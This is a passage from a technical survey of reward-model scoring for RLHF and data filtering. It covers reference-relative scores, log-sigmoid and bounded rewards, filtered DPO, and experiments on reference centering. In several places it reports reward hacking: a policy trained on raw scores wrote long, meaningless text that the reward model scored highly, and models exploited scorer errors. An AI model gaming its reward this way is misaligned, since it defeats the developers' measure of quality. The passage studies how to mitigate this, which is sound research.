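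A score of zero now means that the response is as good as the reference, so the quality it indicates depends on the reference. In the example, annotators gave the responses to A ratings of 4, 3 and 2, and the responses to B ratings of 3, 2 and 1. The comparison rejects a response to A rated 3 and accepts a response to B rated 2 because A has the better reference.

### Which parts of a score cancel

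To see what else the subtraction does, it helps to write a raw score as a sum of four parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x) + b\,\ell(y) + \varepsilon(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the response's quality on a scale shared by all prompts, $c$ is the prompt offset, $\ell$ is the response's length, $b$ is the number of points the reward model gives per unit of length, and $\varepsilon$ is any remaining error. Subtracting the score of the reference leaves

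$$s(x,y) = \big[q(x,y) - q(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] + b\,\big[\ell(y) - \ell(y_{\text{ref}})\big] + \big[\varepsilon(x,y) - \varepsilon(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The comparison is certain to cancel only the offset. It also cancels the effect of length if the response and the reference are equally long. Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points for every 100 words. A 400-word response then leads an equally good 100-word reference by 0.6 points, which implies a 65 percent chance of winning, and trails an equally good 700-word reference by 0.6 points. Short references therefore make a filter favor long responses, unless the reward model is one of the newer ones that penalize length. The same reasoning applies to bold text, lists and other surface features.

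The method's drawback is in the first bracket, where subtracting the reference's quality removes any real difference in quality between prompts that the response and the reference share. If one language model writes both, a hard prompt will usually make both worse, so excellent answers to an easy question and poor answers to a hard one can all score near zero.

This loss would not occur if the reference had the same quality on every prompt. Then $q(x,y_{\text{ref}})$ would be a constant, so the subtraction would remove the offset and preserve the differences in quality between prompts, and a cutoff on $s$ would be a cutoff on quality. No common source of references guarantees constant quality, but some come closer than others.

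### Choosing the reference

| Reference | A positive score means | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answer | Better than a person's answer | Expensive, and usually only one per prompt |
| One sample from a language model | Better than one attempt by that model | Depends on the luck of the draw |
| Mean score of several samples | Better than the model's average attempt | Easy to beat on prompts where the model is weak |
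| High quantile of many samples | Better than most of the model's attempts | Needs many samples, or a way to predict the quantile |
| Stock refusal | Less harmful than declining to answer | Useless as a test of helpfulness |

Human writers can aim for the same standard on every prompt, so their answers may come closest to a reference of constant quality. But reward-model scores also depend on writing style. A reward model that favors the style of language models would score the human answers too low, making them too easy to beat.

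A stock refusal is a sensible reference for harmlessness because it is about equally harmless whatever the prompt. Wang and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on transforming and combining rewards, used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they wanted a good reference that the model could achieve, so they chose the 85th percentile of the model's own response scores.

They estimated this percentile by sampling 64 responses per prompt and training two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 85th percentile lies about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. For a prompt with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the reference score would be about 3.1, whether or not any actual response has that score. The predictors reduce the noise from individual samples but add prediction errors.

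When the reference is a single sample, luck in its score affects the result. The reference for B scored 0, but another attempt by the same model might have scored 1. B's middle response would then have dropped from +0.5 to −0.5 and failed. The error is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. In effect, the subtraction replaces the old prompt offset with a new, random one. For comparisons across prompts, the subtraction helps only if the new offsets are smaller than the old ones.

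Averaging several references reduces this noise. If the scores of a model's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of $k$ independent samples has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k}$. That is 0.58 for three samples, 0.45 for five and 0.32 for ten. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the samples share, such as a mistake the reward model makes on every response to the prompt.

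Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tested how many references are needed. Before training, they sampled up to five responses to each prompt from the starting model and scored them. During training, they subtracted the mean of these scores from the score of each new response, which is reference centering. They compared the resulting model with one trained on raw scores:

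| References per prompt | Helpfulness: wins minus losses | Harmlessness: wins minus losses | Win rate on dialogues | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 15.7 | 49.2% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 14.7 | 11.7 | 52.4% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 54.4% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 judged the responses in the first two columns of results, and people decided the cases where its verdicts were tied or inconsistent. A separate reward model judged the responses in the last two columns. On helpfulness, centering with one reference barely improved on raw scores, while three references gave a clear gain. The other columns show a weaker trend or none. The first two columns use only about 100 prompts each, so the differences between three and five references could easily be due to chance.

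### Defining "good" as better than the reference

So far, the reference has served only to remove an offset. Wang and colleagues gave it a larger role by using it to define what counts as a good response. They wanted to know which function of the raw score a developer should use as the reward in RLHF, and derived the answer in four steps:

1. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original language model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The goal is a new model whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x) \cdot p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. This is what one would get by sampling from the original model and keeping only the good responses.
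2. If RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model has a weight of 1, training on a reward $u$ ideally leads to probabilities proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x) \cdot e^{u(x,y)}$.
3. The two expressions match if $u(x,y) = \log p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$.
4. If "good" means preferred to the reference, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability as the sigmoid of $s$. The reward should therefore be

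$$u(x,y) = \log \text{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Other weights give the same function if the target changes to match. Using the log-sigmoid of the raw score without the reference would not work. The log-sigmoid is curved, so a prompt's arbitrary offset would determine whether its responses fell on the steep part or the flat part.

The curve treats improvements differently depending on where they start:

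| Reference-relative score | Chance of beating the reference | Log of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | −3.05 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Raising a response's score relative to the reference from −3 to −1 adds 1.74 to the reward, while raising it from 1 to 3 adds only 0.26. Training therefore concentrates on responses that are worse than the reference.

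Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat a good reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. People would hardly notice the difference between them, but their raw scores differ by 2.3 points. Training on raw scores would multiply the probability of the second response, relative to the first, by $e^{2.3}$, or about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such responses reliably, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify noise.

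The transformation also makes it easier to combine reward models. Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of beating the references on helpfulness and the same probability on harmlessness, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their reference-relative scores both sum to 4.39, because the second response's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. Adding the logs of the probabilities instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. If the two judgments are independent, this product is the probability that the response is good in both respects.

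A developer who filters with one reward model and one reference gains nothing by applying the log-sigmoid to $s$. The log-sigmoid always rises with $s$, so any cutoff on either value has an equivalent cutoff on the other that passes the same responses.

The experiments supported the idea for training. Wang and colleagues used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model and public preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared models that had drifted equally far from the starting point, using a larger reward model and a larger version of PaLM 2 as judges. Models trained on the transformed reward won more often under both judges at every level of drift. Their responses also made less use of list formatting and advice to consult a professional, both of which raised the reward without improving the answer.

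Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as one would expect, since shifting all scores for a prompt by the same amount does not affect the ideal result of RLHF. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse.

The theory is compatible with the gains that Shen and colleagues got from subtraction alone, because it concerns only the ideal end point, which real training may not reach. Subtracting a baseline can help along the way by making the training signal less variable. Part of the gain may also come from rescaling, since Shen and colleagues multiplied the centered rewards by a factor to bring them back to their original scale.

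### Using the probability itself as the reward

The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so one terrible response can still produce a very large negative reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) remove the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses the chance that the response beats the reference as the reward, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

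With several references, the result is the average of the response's chances of beating each one. This differs slightly from subtracting the references' mean score. Suppose a response scores 2 and three references score 0, 0 and 6. The references' mean is also 2, so subtracting it gives 0, which corresponds to a 50 percent chance of winning. Averaging the separate chances (0.88, 0.88 and 0.02) gives 59 percent, because one unusually high reference out of three can lower the average by at most 33 percentage points.

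The team trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with each kind of reward. DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, then compared its responses with those of the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and graded it from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench:

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
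| Log-sigmoid with an 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Raw score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The model trained on raw scores learned to write long, often meaningless text that the reward model scored highly. The method in the fourth row uses no reference and rescales each score by the lowest and highest scores seen so far. It performs nearly as well as Preference as Reward, so most of the benefit seems to come from limiting the size of the reward. The reference still matters when a sigmoid sets the limit. In a separate test, applying the sigmoid to the raw score did much worse than applying it to the difference between the response's score and the reference's score.

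How much the method improves on raw scores also depends on the setup. Fu and colleagues used a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, and found that a stronger penalty or a simple ceiling on the reward also reduced the damage. They acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main advantage is that quality stays high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

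The benefit was smaller with GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each one's reward. For one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score did slightly better, with a final win rate of 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues think their method mainly helps algorithms that train a second network to predict rewards, because extreme rewards are hard to predict. GRPO has no such network. It also removes prompt offsets by itself, since the other responses in the group act as references.

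Unlike Shen and colleagues, they found that one reference per prompt worked as well as ten. The limited reward may explain part of the difference. Training also combines results from thousands of prompts, so errors in individual references can partly average out. A filter doesn't have this averaging, because each decision depends on the reference for that one prompt.

They also checked whether the predicted chance of beating the reference was accurate. It tracked the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3 up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, and became unreliable above that. A filter that requires a 95 percent chance of winning would rely on the range where the prediction was least accurate. However, the responses in this test came from models that had trained on the scores and learned to exploit their errors, so the prediction may be more accurate for ordinary responses.

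### Separate scores or a side-by-side comparison

In all of these methods, the reward model scores the response and the reference separately. A developer can instead show both texts to a judge and ask which is better. The judge can detect that one answer includes a step the other omits, but this method requires a new comparison for every response. It often requires a second comparison with the order reversed, because some judges favor whichever answer comes first.

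A judge that compares responses in pairs can also be inconsistent. It might prefer the reference to response A, and response B to the reference, but still prefer A to B. This can't happen when each response is scored separately, because B's score would have to be higher than A's.

Landesberg tested both approaches with the same judge, GPT-5, on 7,000 pairs of responses. In one condition, the judge gave each response a separate grade from 0 to 100. In the other, it saw both responses and chose one or declared a tie. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge's picks achieved:

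| | Separate grades | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the labels when neither judge nor labels had a tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from breaking ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, so it often gave both responses the same one. In 3,662 pairs, the grades were tied although the labels favored one response. When GPT-5 saw the responses in these pairs side by side, it nearly always chose a winner, and 78.5 percent of its choices matched the labels. A trained reward model's scores can take almost any value, so it rarely produces exact ties and would benefit less from seeing both responses.

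An experiment by Liu and colleagues, who developed the DeepSeek-GRM reward models, fits this explanation. They trained two models from the same language model, one to score responses separately and the other to compare pairs, each on all the training data that suited it. Their average accuracy on four tests was almost the same, at 68.6 percent for the scoring model and 69.0 percent for the pairwise model. The pairwise model did better on RewardBench, with 87.1 percent against 81.7, but slightly worse on two of the other tests.

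Landesberg's 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one response is deliberately unhelpful, which makes them easy for the judge and raises the recovery figures. Choosing between two responses is also easier than choosing among four, and in a stricter test with four responses per prompt, side-by-side judging did worse than separate grading. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, recovery was 26.2 percent for separate grades and 12.3 percent when the judge compared every pair. With GPT-5, it was 79.8 and 68.6 percent. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so they don't show that separate grades are generally better, but they do show that the large gain from side-by-side judging on pairs isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

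The quality of the reference matters more when the judge returns only a verdict than when it returns scores. With scores, a reference that is far too good or too bad doesn't change the ranking, because subtracting its score shifts every response by the same amount. But if every response loses to an outstanding reference, the verdicts are identical and don't show which response is better. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports this kind of problem in rankings of language models. Very strong and very weak models made poor references, and a bad choice lowered the correlation with human rankings by up to 0.30. The choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

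Developers now use side-by-side comparison with a reference as a training reward. For tasks without a checkable answer, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains a language model with a judge that estimates the chance of a response beating a fixed reference. *RRC* (2026) describes a variant in which the model in training writes the reference itself, always picking the most likely next word. This reference stays competitive because it improves along with the model, but a 60 percent chance of winning then reflects a better response at the end of training than at the start. With a fixed reference, the same chance of winning means the same thing throughout training, but the comparison stops being useful once the model wins nearly every time.

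Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three rewards while testing a method of their own. All three used the same judge, a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, and the same 7,500 prompts from real users. The first reward was a separate grade from 1 to 10. The second depended on whether the response beat a reference written by GPT-4o. The third was also a separate grade from 1 to 10, but the judge followed criteria that another model had written for each prompt. The table shows average results on five benchmarks of chat, instruction following and creative writing:

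| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Separate grade | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Side by side with a GPT-4o reference | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Separate grade with criteria for each prompt | 40.1 | 67.1 |

Comparison with a reference raised the average by about four points over a plain grade for both models, though the plain grade did slightly better on creative writing and on one of the chat benchmarks. GPT-4o also judged all the benchmarks, which may have favored models that had learned to beat GPT-4o's own answers. In the last row, the judge had specific criteria for each prompt and produced equally useful rewards without seeing a reference, which suggests that much of the problem with the plain grade was a vague standard.

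## Does filtering against a reference select better data than raw scores do?

A reward affects every step of training, whereas a filter is applied once to select the examples a model will learn from. The argument for filtering against a reference is that a language model should gain little from an example worse than what it can already write.

### Dropping pairs that the model can already beat

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the model's starting point.

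DPO makes the preferred response more likely even if that response is poor. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so making a poor response more likely leaves less probability for good ones. They worry less about good responses labeled "rejected", because the model can still write many other good responses.

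Their method, filtered DPO, brings back a reward model to check the preferred responses. Each pass through the data has four steps:

1. The language model writes one new response to every prompt.
2. The reward model scores the new response and the preferred response from the dataset.
3. If the new response scores higher, the pair leaves the dataset for good.
4. The language model trains on the remaining pairs.

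The new response is the reference, and a pair stays only while its preferred response scores at least as high as the reference. The filter gets stricter as the model improves. It would get stricter even if the model stayed the same, because each pass draws a new reference at random and a pair must survive every comparison. A preferred response that scores higher than 90 percent of what the model writes has a 90 percent chance of surviving one comparison, but only a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten. A response that scores higher than half of the model's output has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten.

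Morimura and colleagues tested filtered DPO on small language models from the Pythia family, using datasets whose quality they controlled. For the low-quality set, the starting model generated two responses to each prompt and a larger reward model chose the preferred one. For the high-quality set, the preferred response was the best of 16. A mixed set drew half its prompts from each. Plain DPO did worse on the mixed set than on the high-quality set, but filtered DPO on the mixed set did about as well as plain DPO on the high-quality one. With the smaller of two language models, filtering also improved results on the low-quality set by 4.1 percent, with a standard error of 1.9.

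A second test used public dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. A quarter of the responses came from the original datasets and the starting model wrote the rest. The table shows averages over three runs:

| Data | Method | Score from the larger reward model | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | DPO | 1.42 | 54.3% |
| Helpfulness | Filtered DPO | 1.94 | 62.8% |
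| Harmlessness | DPO | 2.66 | 89.1% |
| Harmlessness | Filtered DPO | 3.20 | 94.4% |

The larger reward model had also labelled the training pairs, so its scores are not an independent check. Win rates judged by GPT-4o also improved.

Morimura and colleagues also tried dropping a pair only if the new response won by at least a given margin. Larger margins dropped fewer pairs and generally made the results worse, so it was better to drop too many pairs than too few.

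These experiments compare filtered DPO with no filtering. They are good evidence that removing weak preferred responses helps, but they don't show that comparison with a reference identifies those responses more accurately than a raw-score cutoff would. A cutoff that removed the same number of pairs might have done as well, especially on data built by mixing better and worse responses.

### Other filters that use a difference in scores

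In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a fixed reference, the Llama 3 base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. They gave Llama 3 models only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and the models wrote plausible requests and answered them, producing 4 million examples. To judge an answer, the team calculated a "reward difference", its raw score minus the score of the base model's answer to the same request. They treated a positive difference as a sign that the example could be useful for training.

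A base model is a weak reference, so a response can score higher than the base model's without being good. A large difference is also ambiguous, because the response may be excellent or the base model may have failed completely on that request. Xu and colleagues calculate the raw scores as well, which would help a user tell these cases apart.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, use score differences to filter prompts instead of responses. They assume that an unclear prompt leads to responses that are poor and vary a lot in quality. In their main experiments, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct writes 64 responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring one becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. They keep the prompt if it meets three conditions:

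- The rejected response has a high raw score.
- The rejected response is long.
- The gap between the two scores is small.

A small gap is good in this method, whereas a large reward difference is good in Magpie. The two don't conflict, because the gap measures how much a model's responses to a prompt vary, while the reward difference measures how much higher a response scores than a weak model's response.

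The first condition is a raw cutoff, and only the gap is unaffected by prompt offsets. In the earlier example, prompt A had a lowest score of 4 and a gap of 2, while prompt B had a lowest score of −1 and a gap of 3. Adding 5 to all of B's scores raises its lowest score to 4, so B might pass the first condition, but its gap is still 3.

Compared with training on unfiltered prompts, the method improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 9.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, 8.7 percent on Arena-Hard and 9.9 percent on WildBench, three benchmarks of open-ended requests. Yu and colleagues also report that a 70-billion-parameter model rose from 67.5 to 82.9 on Arena-Hard, but 67.5 was its score before any of this training, so the increase reflects both the training and the filter. The main results use all three conditions together, so they don't show whether the raw score or the gap matters more.

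*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) filters preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses DPO's implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the trained model is than its starting version to write a given response. It measures a pair's difficulty by the gap in this reward between the preferred and rejected responses.

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combine a comparison within each prompt with a raw cutoff. They scored the pairs in five public preference datasets with FsfairX. In four of them, the preferred response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Some of the disagreements are probably errors by FsfairX, which is less accurate when the better response is shorter.

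For their own dataset, UltraMix, they first kept only pairs in which the preferred response scored higher than the other one. They then removed pairs whose preferred response had a raw score in the bottom quarter of its source dataset, or in the bottom 80 percent for a dataset of coding problems. Setting a separate cutoff for each dataset keeps one from supplying most of the data just because its average score is higher. They also filtered by prompt quality and difficulty, as graded by a language model.

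The table shows average results on 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO was the best of the five original datasets.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more math and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With more information requests and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

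The first version barely beat TuluDPO on the Llama model. Requests for information made up 48.6 percent of TuluDPO but only 28.5 percent of the filtered data. The last 3,000 pairs restored some of these requests, even though their prompts had only average quality grades. Results then improved on both models. A filter therefore needs to find good responses without removing too many of the prompts a model should learn from. Because Djuhera and colleagues used several filters at once, their results don't show whether the raw cutoff or the comparison within each pair contributed more.

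### The same reward models with and without references

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reference. A test of that effect has to use the same reward model on the same responses, keep the same number of them, and change only whether it subtracts a reference score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran this test as part of Poolwise, and subtracting the reference scores made the selections worse.

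Two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each wrote six references for every HelpSteer prompt. The team subtracted the mean score of a prompt's twelve references from the score of each rated response to that prompt and, as before, kept the 454 highest-scoring responses out of 1,512. The subtraction didn't change the order of the responses to each prompt, so any difference in quality had to come from how many responses to each prompt the team kept.

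| Reward model | Share of the selection replaced | Average rating of those removed | Average rating of those added | Change in the selection's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| URM-8B | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
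| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

In the first row, reference centering replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced, a difference of −0.66. Since this affected half of the selection, the overall average changed by 0.50 × (−0.66), or −0.33.

For four of the six reward models, the newly selected data was worse than a random selection, which would average 2.83. Selecting by raw scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B improved on a random selection by 0.45 points. Centering removed about three quarters of that improvement, but only about a seventh of DPA's.

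The 95 percent interval for the change lay below zero for every model. The loss also appeared at every selection size tested, from 10 to 70 percent of the pool. Two language-model judges also showed losses, of 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5. WildReward-8B, whose developers wanted its scores to be comparable across conversations, lost 0.17 points.

### Why the selections got worse

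Centering moved places from prompts with good answers to prompts with poor ones. The one-third of prompts whose responses were rated worst gained 28 to 91 of the 454 places, depending on the reward model.

The references probably caused this shift because they were better on the same prompts where the rated responses were better. Subtracting the reference scores therefore removed real differences in quality between prompts along with the offsets.

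The loss suggests that the differences between prompts in these raw scores contained more useful information than arbitrary offset. The two Skywork models had the largest losses, even though they were trained only on pairs. That training leaves the offsets free, so one might expect centering to help these models most.

The effect should be strong when prompts differ a lot in how well models handle them, as they do on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 541 prompts with six responses each and kept the top 30 percent, or 974 responses. On 218 of the prompts, all six responses followed the instructions. These prompts supply 1,308 correct responses, more than enough to fill the selection, so a scorer that recognized them could select perfectly without being able to rank responses to the same prompt.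 Centering subtracts much of the information that would identify such prompts, and it lowered the share of selected responses that followed the instructions by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. The loss was clear for all six reward models.

The results were more mixed on summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had summaries from eight systems, and quality was measured as the share of key facts a summary included, from 0 to 1. Four of the six reward models clearly selected worse summaries after centering, by up to 0.052. Tulu-3's selections were 0.007 worse and ArmoRM's were 0.003 better, but both differences could be due to chance.

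### Would better references help?

The size of the loss depends on which model writes the references. On HelpSteer, using only the six references from Qwen instead of all twelve made the selections worse by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points. Using only the six from Llama changed the results by between −0.04 and +0.04. Six references from a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini, led to a smaller loss than six from either of the others: 0.26 points for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and 0.02 for DPA, which could be due to chance. No set of references produced a gain on HelpSteer.

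Using more references reduces noise but doesn't solve the problem either. In another version of the test, the other rated responses to the same prompt served as references. Centering on one of them lowered the average rating of the selection by 0.19 to 0.30 points, and centering on three lowered it by 0.14 to 0.21. By extrapolation, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that even an unlimited number of references would leave a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 points, so noise in the references explains only part of the loss.

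A developer might instead subtract only part of the reference score. The team tried fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, chose the best on one half of the prompts and applied it to the other half, then repeated this with the halves swapped. Across six reward models, the best fraction was zero in eleven of the twelve cases and 0.1 in the other.

They also fitted a more flexible formula to the human ratings:

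$$\hat{u} = a + b_W\,(r - \mu_{\text{ref}}) + b_B\,\mu_{\text{ref}}$$

In this formula, $\hat{u}$ is the predicted rating, $r$ is the response's raw score and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean score of the references. The weight $b_W$ applies to the centered score, $r - \mu_{\text{ref}}$, and $b_B$ applies to $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The formula ranks responses by raw score if the two weights are equal and positive, and by centered score if $b_B$ is zero. The fitted weights can also fall anywhere in between, so if the references contained useful extra information, the formula should have been able to capture it.

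On prompts not used in the fit, the selections differed from those based on raw scores by −0.011 to +0.018 points, and all of these differences could be due to chance. Several other formulas also gave no clear improvement. The largest gain was 0.024 points, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.051.

In this experiment, a predictor that used only information about the prompt, ignoring differences between responses to the same prompt, selected sets with average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15. The sets selected by the two Skywork models' centered scores were worse, averaging 2.94 and 2.95. For those models on this dataset, knowing which prompts had good responses was more useful for selection than knowing which responses were ahead of their references.

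### Good in itself, or better than what is available?

Raw scores and reference-relative scores are suited to different questions. A developer may want to know whether a response is good in itself, or whether it is better than other responses available for that prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how well each kind of score correlated with two versions of the human ratings on HelpSteer. For the relative versions, they subtracted the average for the other rated responses to the same prompt. The table gives the range over the six reward models:

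| Human judgment | Correlation with raw scores | Correlation with relative scores |
|---|---|---|
| The rating itself | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.40 |
| The rating relative to other responses to the prompt | 0.22 to 0.31 | 0.42 to 0.56 |

For all six models, each kind of score did better on the question it suited. The same trade-off appears when selecting data from HelpSteer2, which has two responses per prompt. When the team kept the top 30 percent by raw score, 21 to 27 percent of the selected responses had a lower rating than the other response to their prompt. Subtracting the other response's score reduced this to 10 to 18 percent. It also lowered the average rating of the selection, though by only 0.01 and 0.03 points for the two Skywork models. A smaller loss makes sense on HelpSteer2, where human raters found almost no difference in quality between prompts.

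The main Poolwise test addresses the first question, because it measures the average rating of the selected responses. Filtered DPO is closer to the second. Suppose people would rate a model's usual answers 3.8 on one prompt and 1.5 on another. A response rated 3.6 on the first prompt is good, but training on it could make the model slightly worse there. A response rated 2.5 on the second prompt is mediocre, but clearly better than the model's usual answers. A raw cutoff would tend to keep the first response, while a comparison with the model's own answers would keep the second.

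A reference used to select training data should come from the model being trained, as it does in filtered DPO. The Poolwise references came from small models chosen without regard to which model would be trained on the selected data. Comparing a response with them could show whether it was better than those models' attempts, but not whether training on it would improve a particular model.

Improving on the model's current answers may still not be enough. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that if a preference dataset contains no excellent responses, the data may not determine which responses are best. DPO would then have no direct signal to make excellent responses more likely. Selection should therefore include plenty of high-quality responses as well as look for clear preferences.

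Modrzejewski and Radzikowski always kept a fixed share of the pool, so their results also don't directly cover a gate that accepts every response that scores higher than its reference. The difference matters if the references are consistently too strong or too weak. Their references were two to three times as long as the rated responses. If this raised every reference score by one point, the centered ranking and the selected set would stay the same, but a gate would accept fewer responses. A gate's standard also varies with the quality of the reference, so it could cause a similar loss in average quality. Measuring that loss would require comparing the gate with a raw cutoff that accepts the same number of responses.

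The most direct test is to train models on both kinds of selection, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did on a small scale. They used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2,449 pairs from each filter. The raw and centered filters shared less than half of their selected data, yet two language-model judges found no clear difference between the resulting models. Neither model clearly beat the starting model, with win rates of 50 to 51 percent. The judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22 to 27 percent of prompts and the other on 8 to 12 percent. Because the training had so little visible effect and the judges were so inconsistent, the experiment could have missed a real difference in the value of the data.

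## Can a reward model be trained so that one cutoff means the same on every prompt?

On HelpSteer, subtracting reference scores removed useful information about which prompts had good answers. A developer who can choose the training data may avoid this loss by collecting judgments that determine the offset. Researchers have tried ratings of single responses, users' reactions to chatbot answers, and comparisons in which annotators may reject every response.

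### What ratings record and comparisons leave out

HelpSteer2-Preference contains both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Wang and colleagues found that the strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the gap between the two helpfulness ratings. The comparisons therefore repeat most of the information about the gap, but they contain no information about how high the ratings are. An annotator could call one response slightly better than another whether the two responses were rated 4 and 3 or 1 and 0.

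Comparisons can separate responses with equal ratings, but some of these preferences may reflect length alone, because annotators were told to prefer the shorter of two responses that seemed otherwise equal.

An advantage of comparisons is that an annotator's strictness doesn't affect them. Someone who rates every response a point lower than colleagues do will still pick the same winner. Strictness does affect ratings, unless several people rate each response and their differences average out.

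Wang and colleagues report that a regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. After their combined model was trained further on comparisons, its scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, so the original scale was mostly lost.

Wang and colleagues conclude that regression models suit data filtering best, because a developer can use either an absolute cutoff or a ranking within each prompt. For Bradley–Terry models, they recommend only the ranking. They note that a response scoring −15 on their combined model is equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one in its pair. This is weak evidence, since almost any imperfect scorer has a score at which good and bad responses are equally common. The better argument is that Bradley–Terry models are trained on comparisons, which don't determine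 each prompt's offset. Wang and colleagues did not test their advice by filtering data with each kind of model.

Predicted ratings can also mislead when annotators avoid the middle of the scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, annotators scored questions from 1 to 5, and over 85 percent of their ratings were 1 or 5. Regression training minimizes squared error, which pushes the model to predict the average rating. If a response is equally likely to get a 1 or a 5, the best prediction is 3, although hardly any annotator would give it a 3. A cutoff of 3 then accepts any response more likely to get a 5 than a 1, which may be too lenient for a developer who must keep terrible responses out.

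### Does the average rating help?

Ratings differ from comparisons in several ways, so a regression model might select better data for reasons unrelated to the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the offset by using the split of the regression loss derived earlier, into an error within each prompt and an error in the prompt's mean. They trained three versions of a reward model:

- One learned the correct average rating for each prompt.
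- One learned shuffled averages, so that each prompt had the average of some other prompt.
- One had no target for the average and learned only the differences within each prompt.

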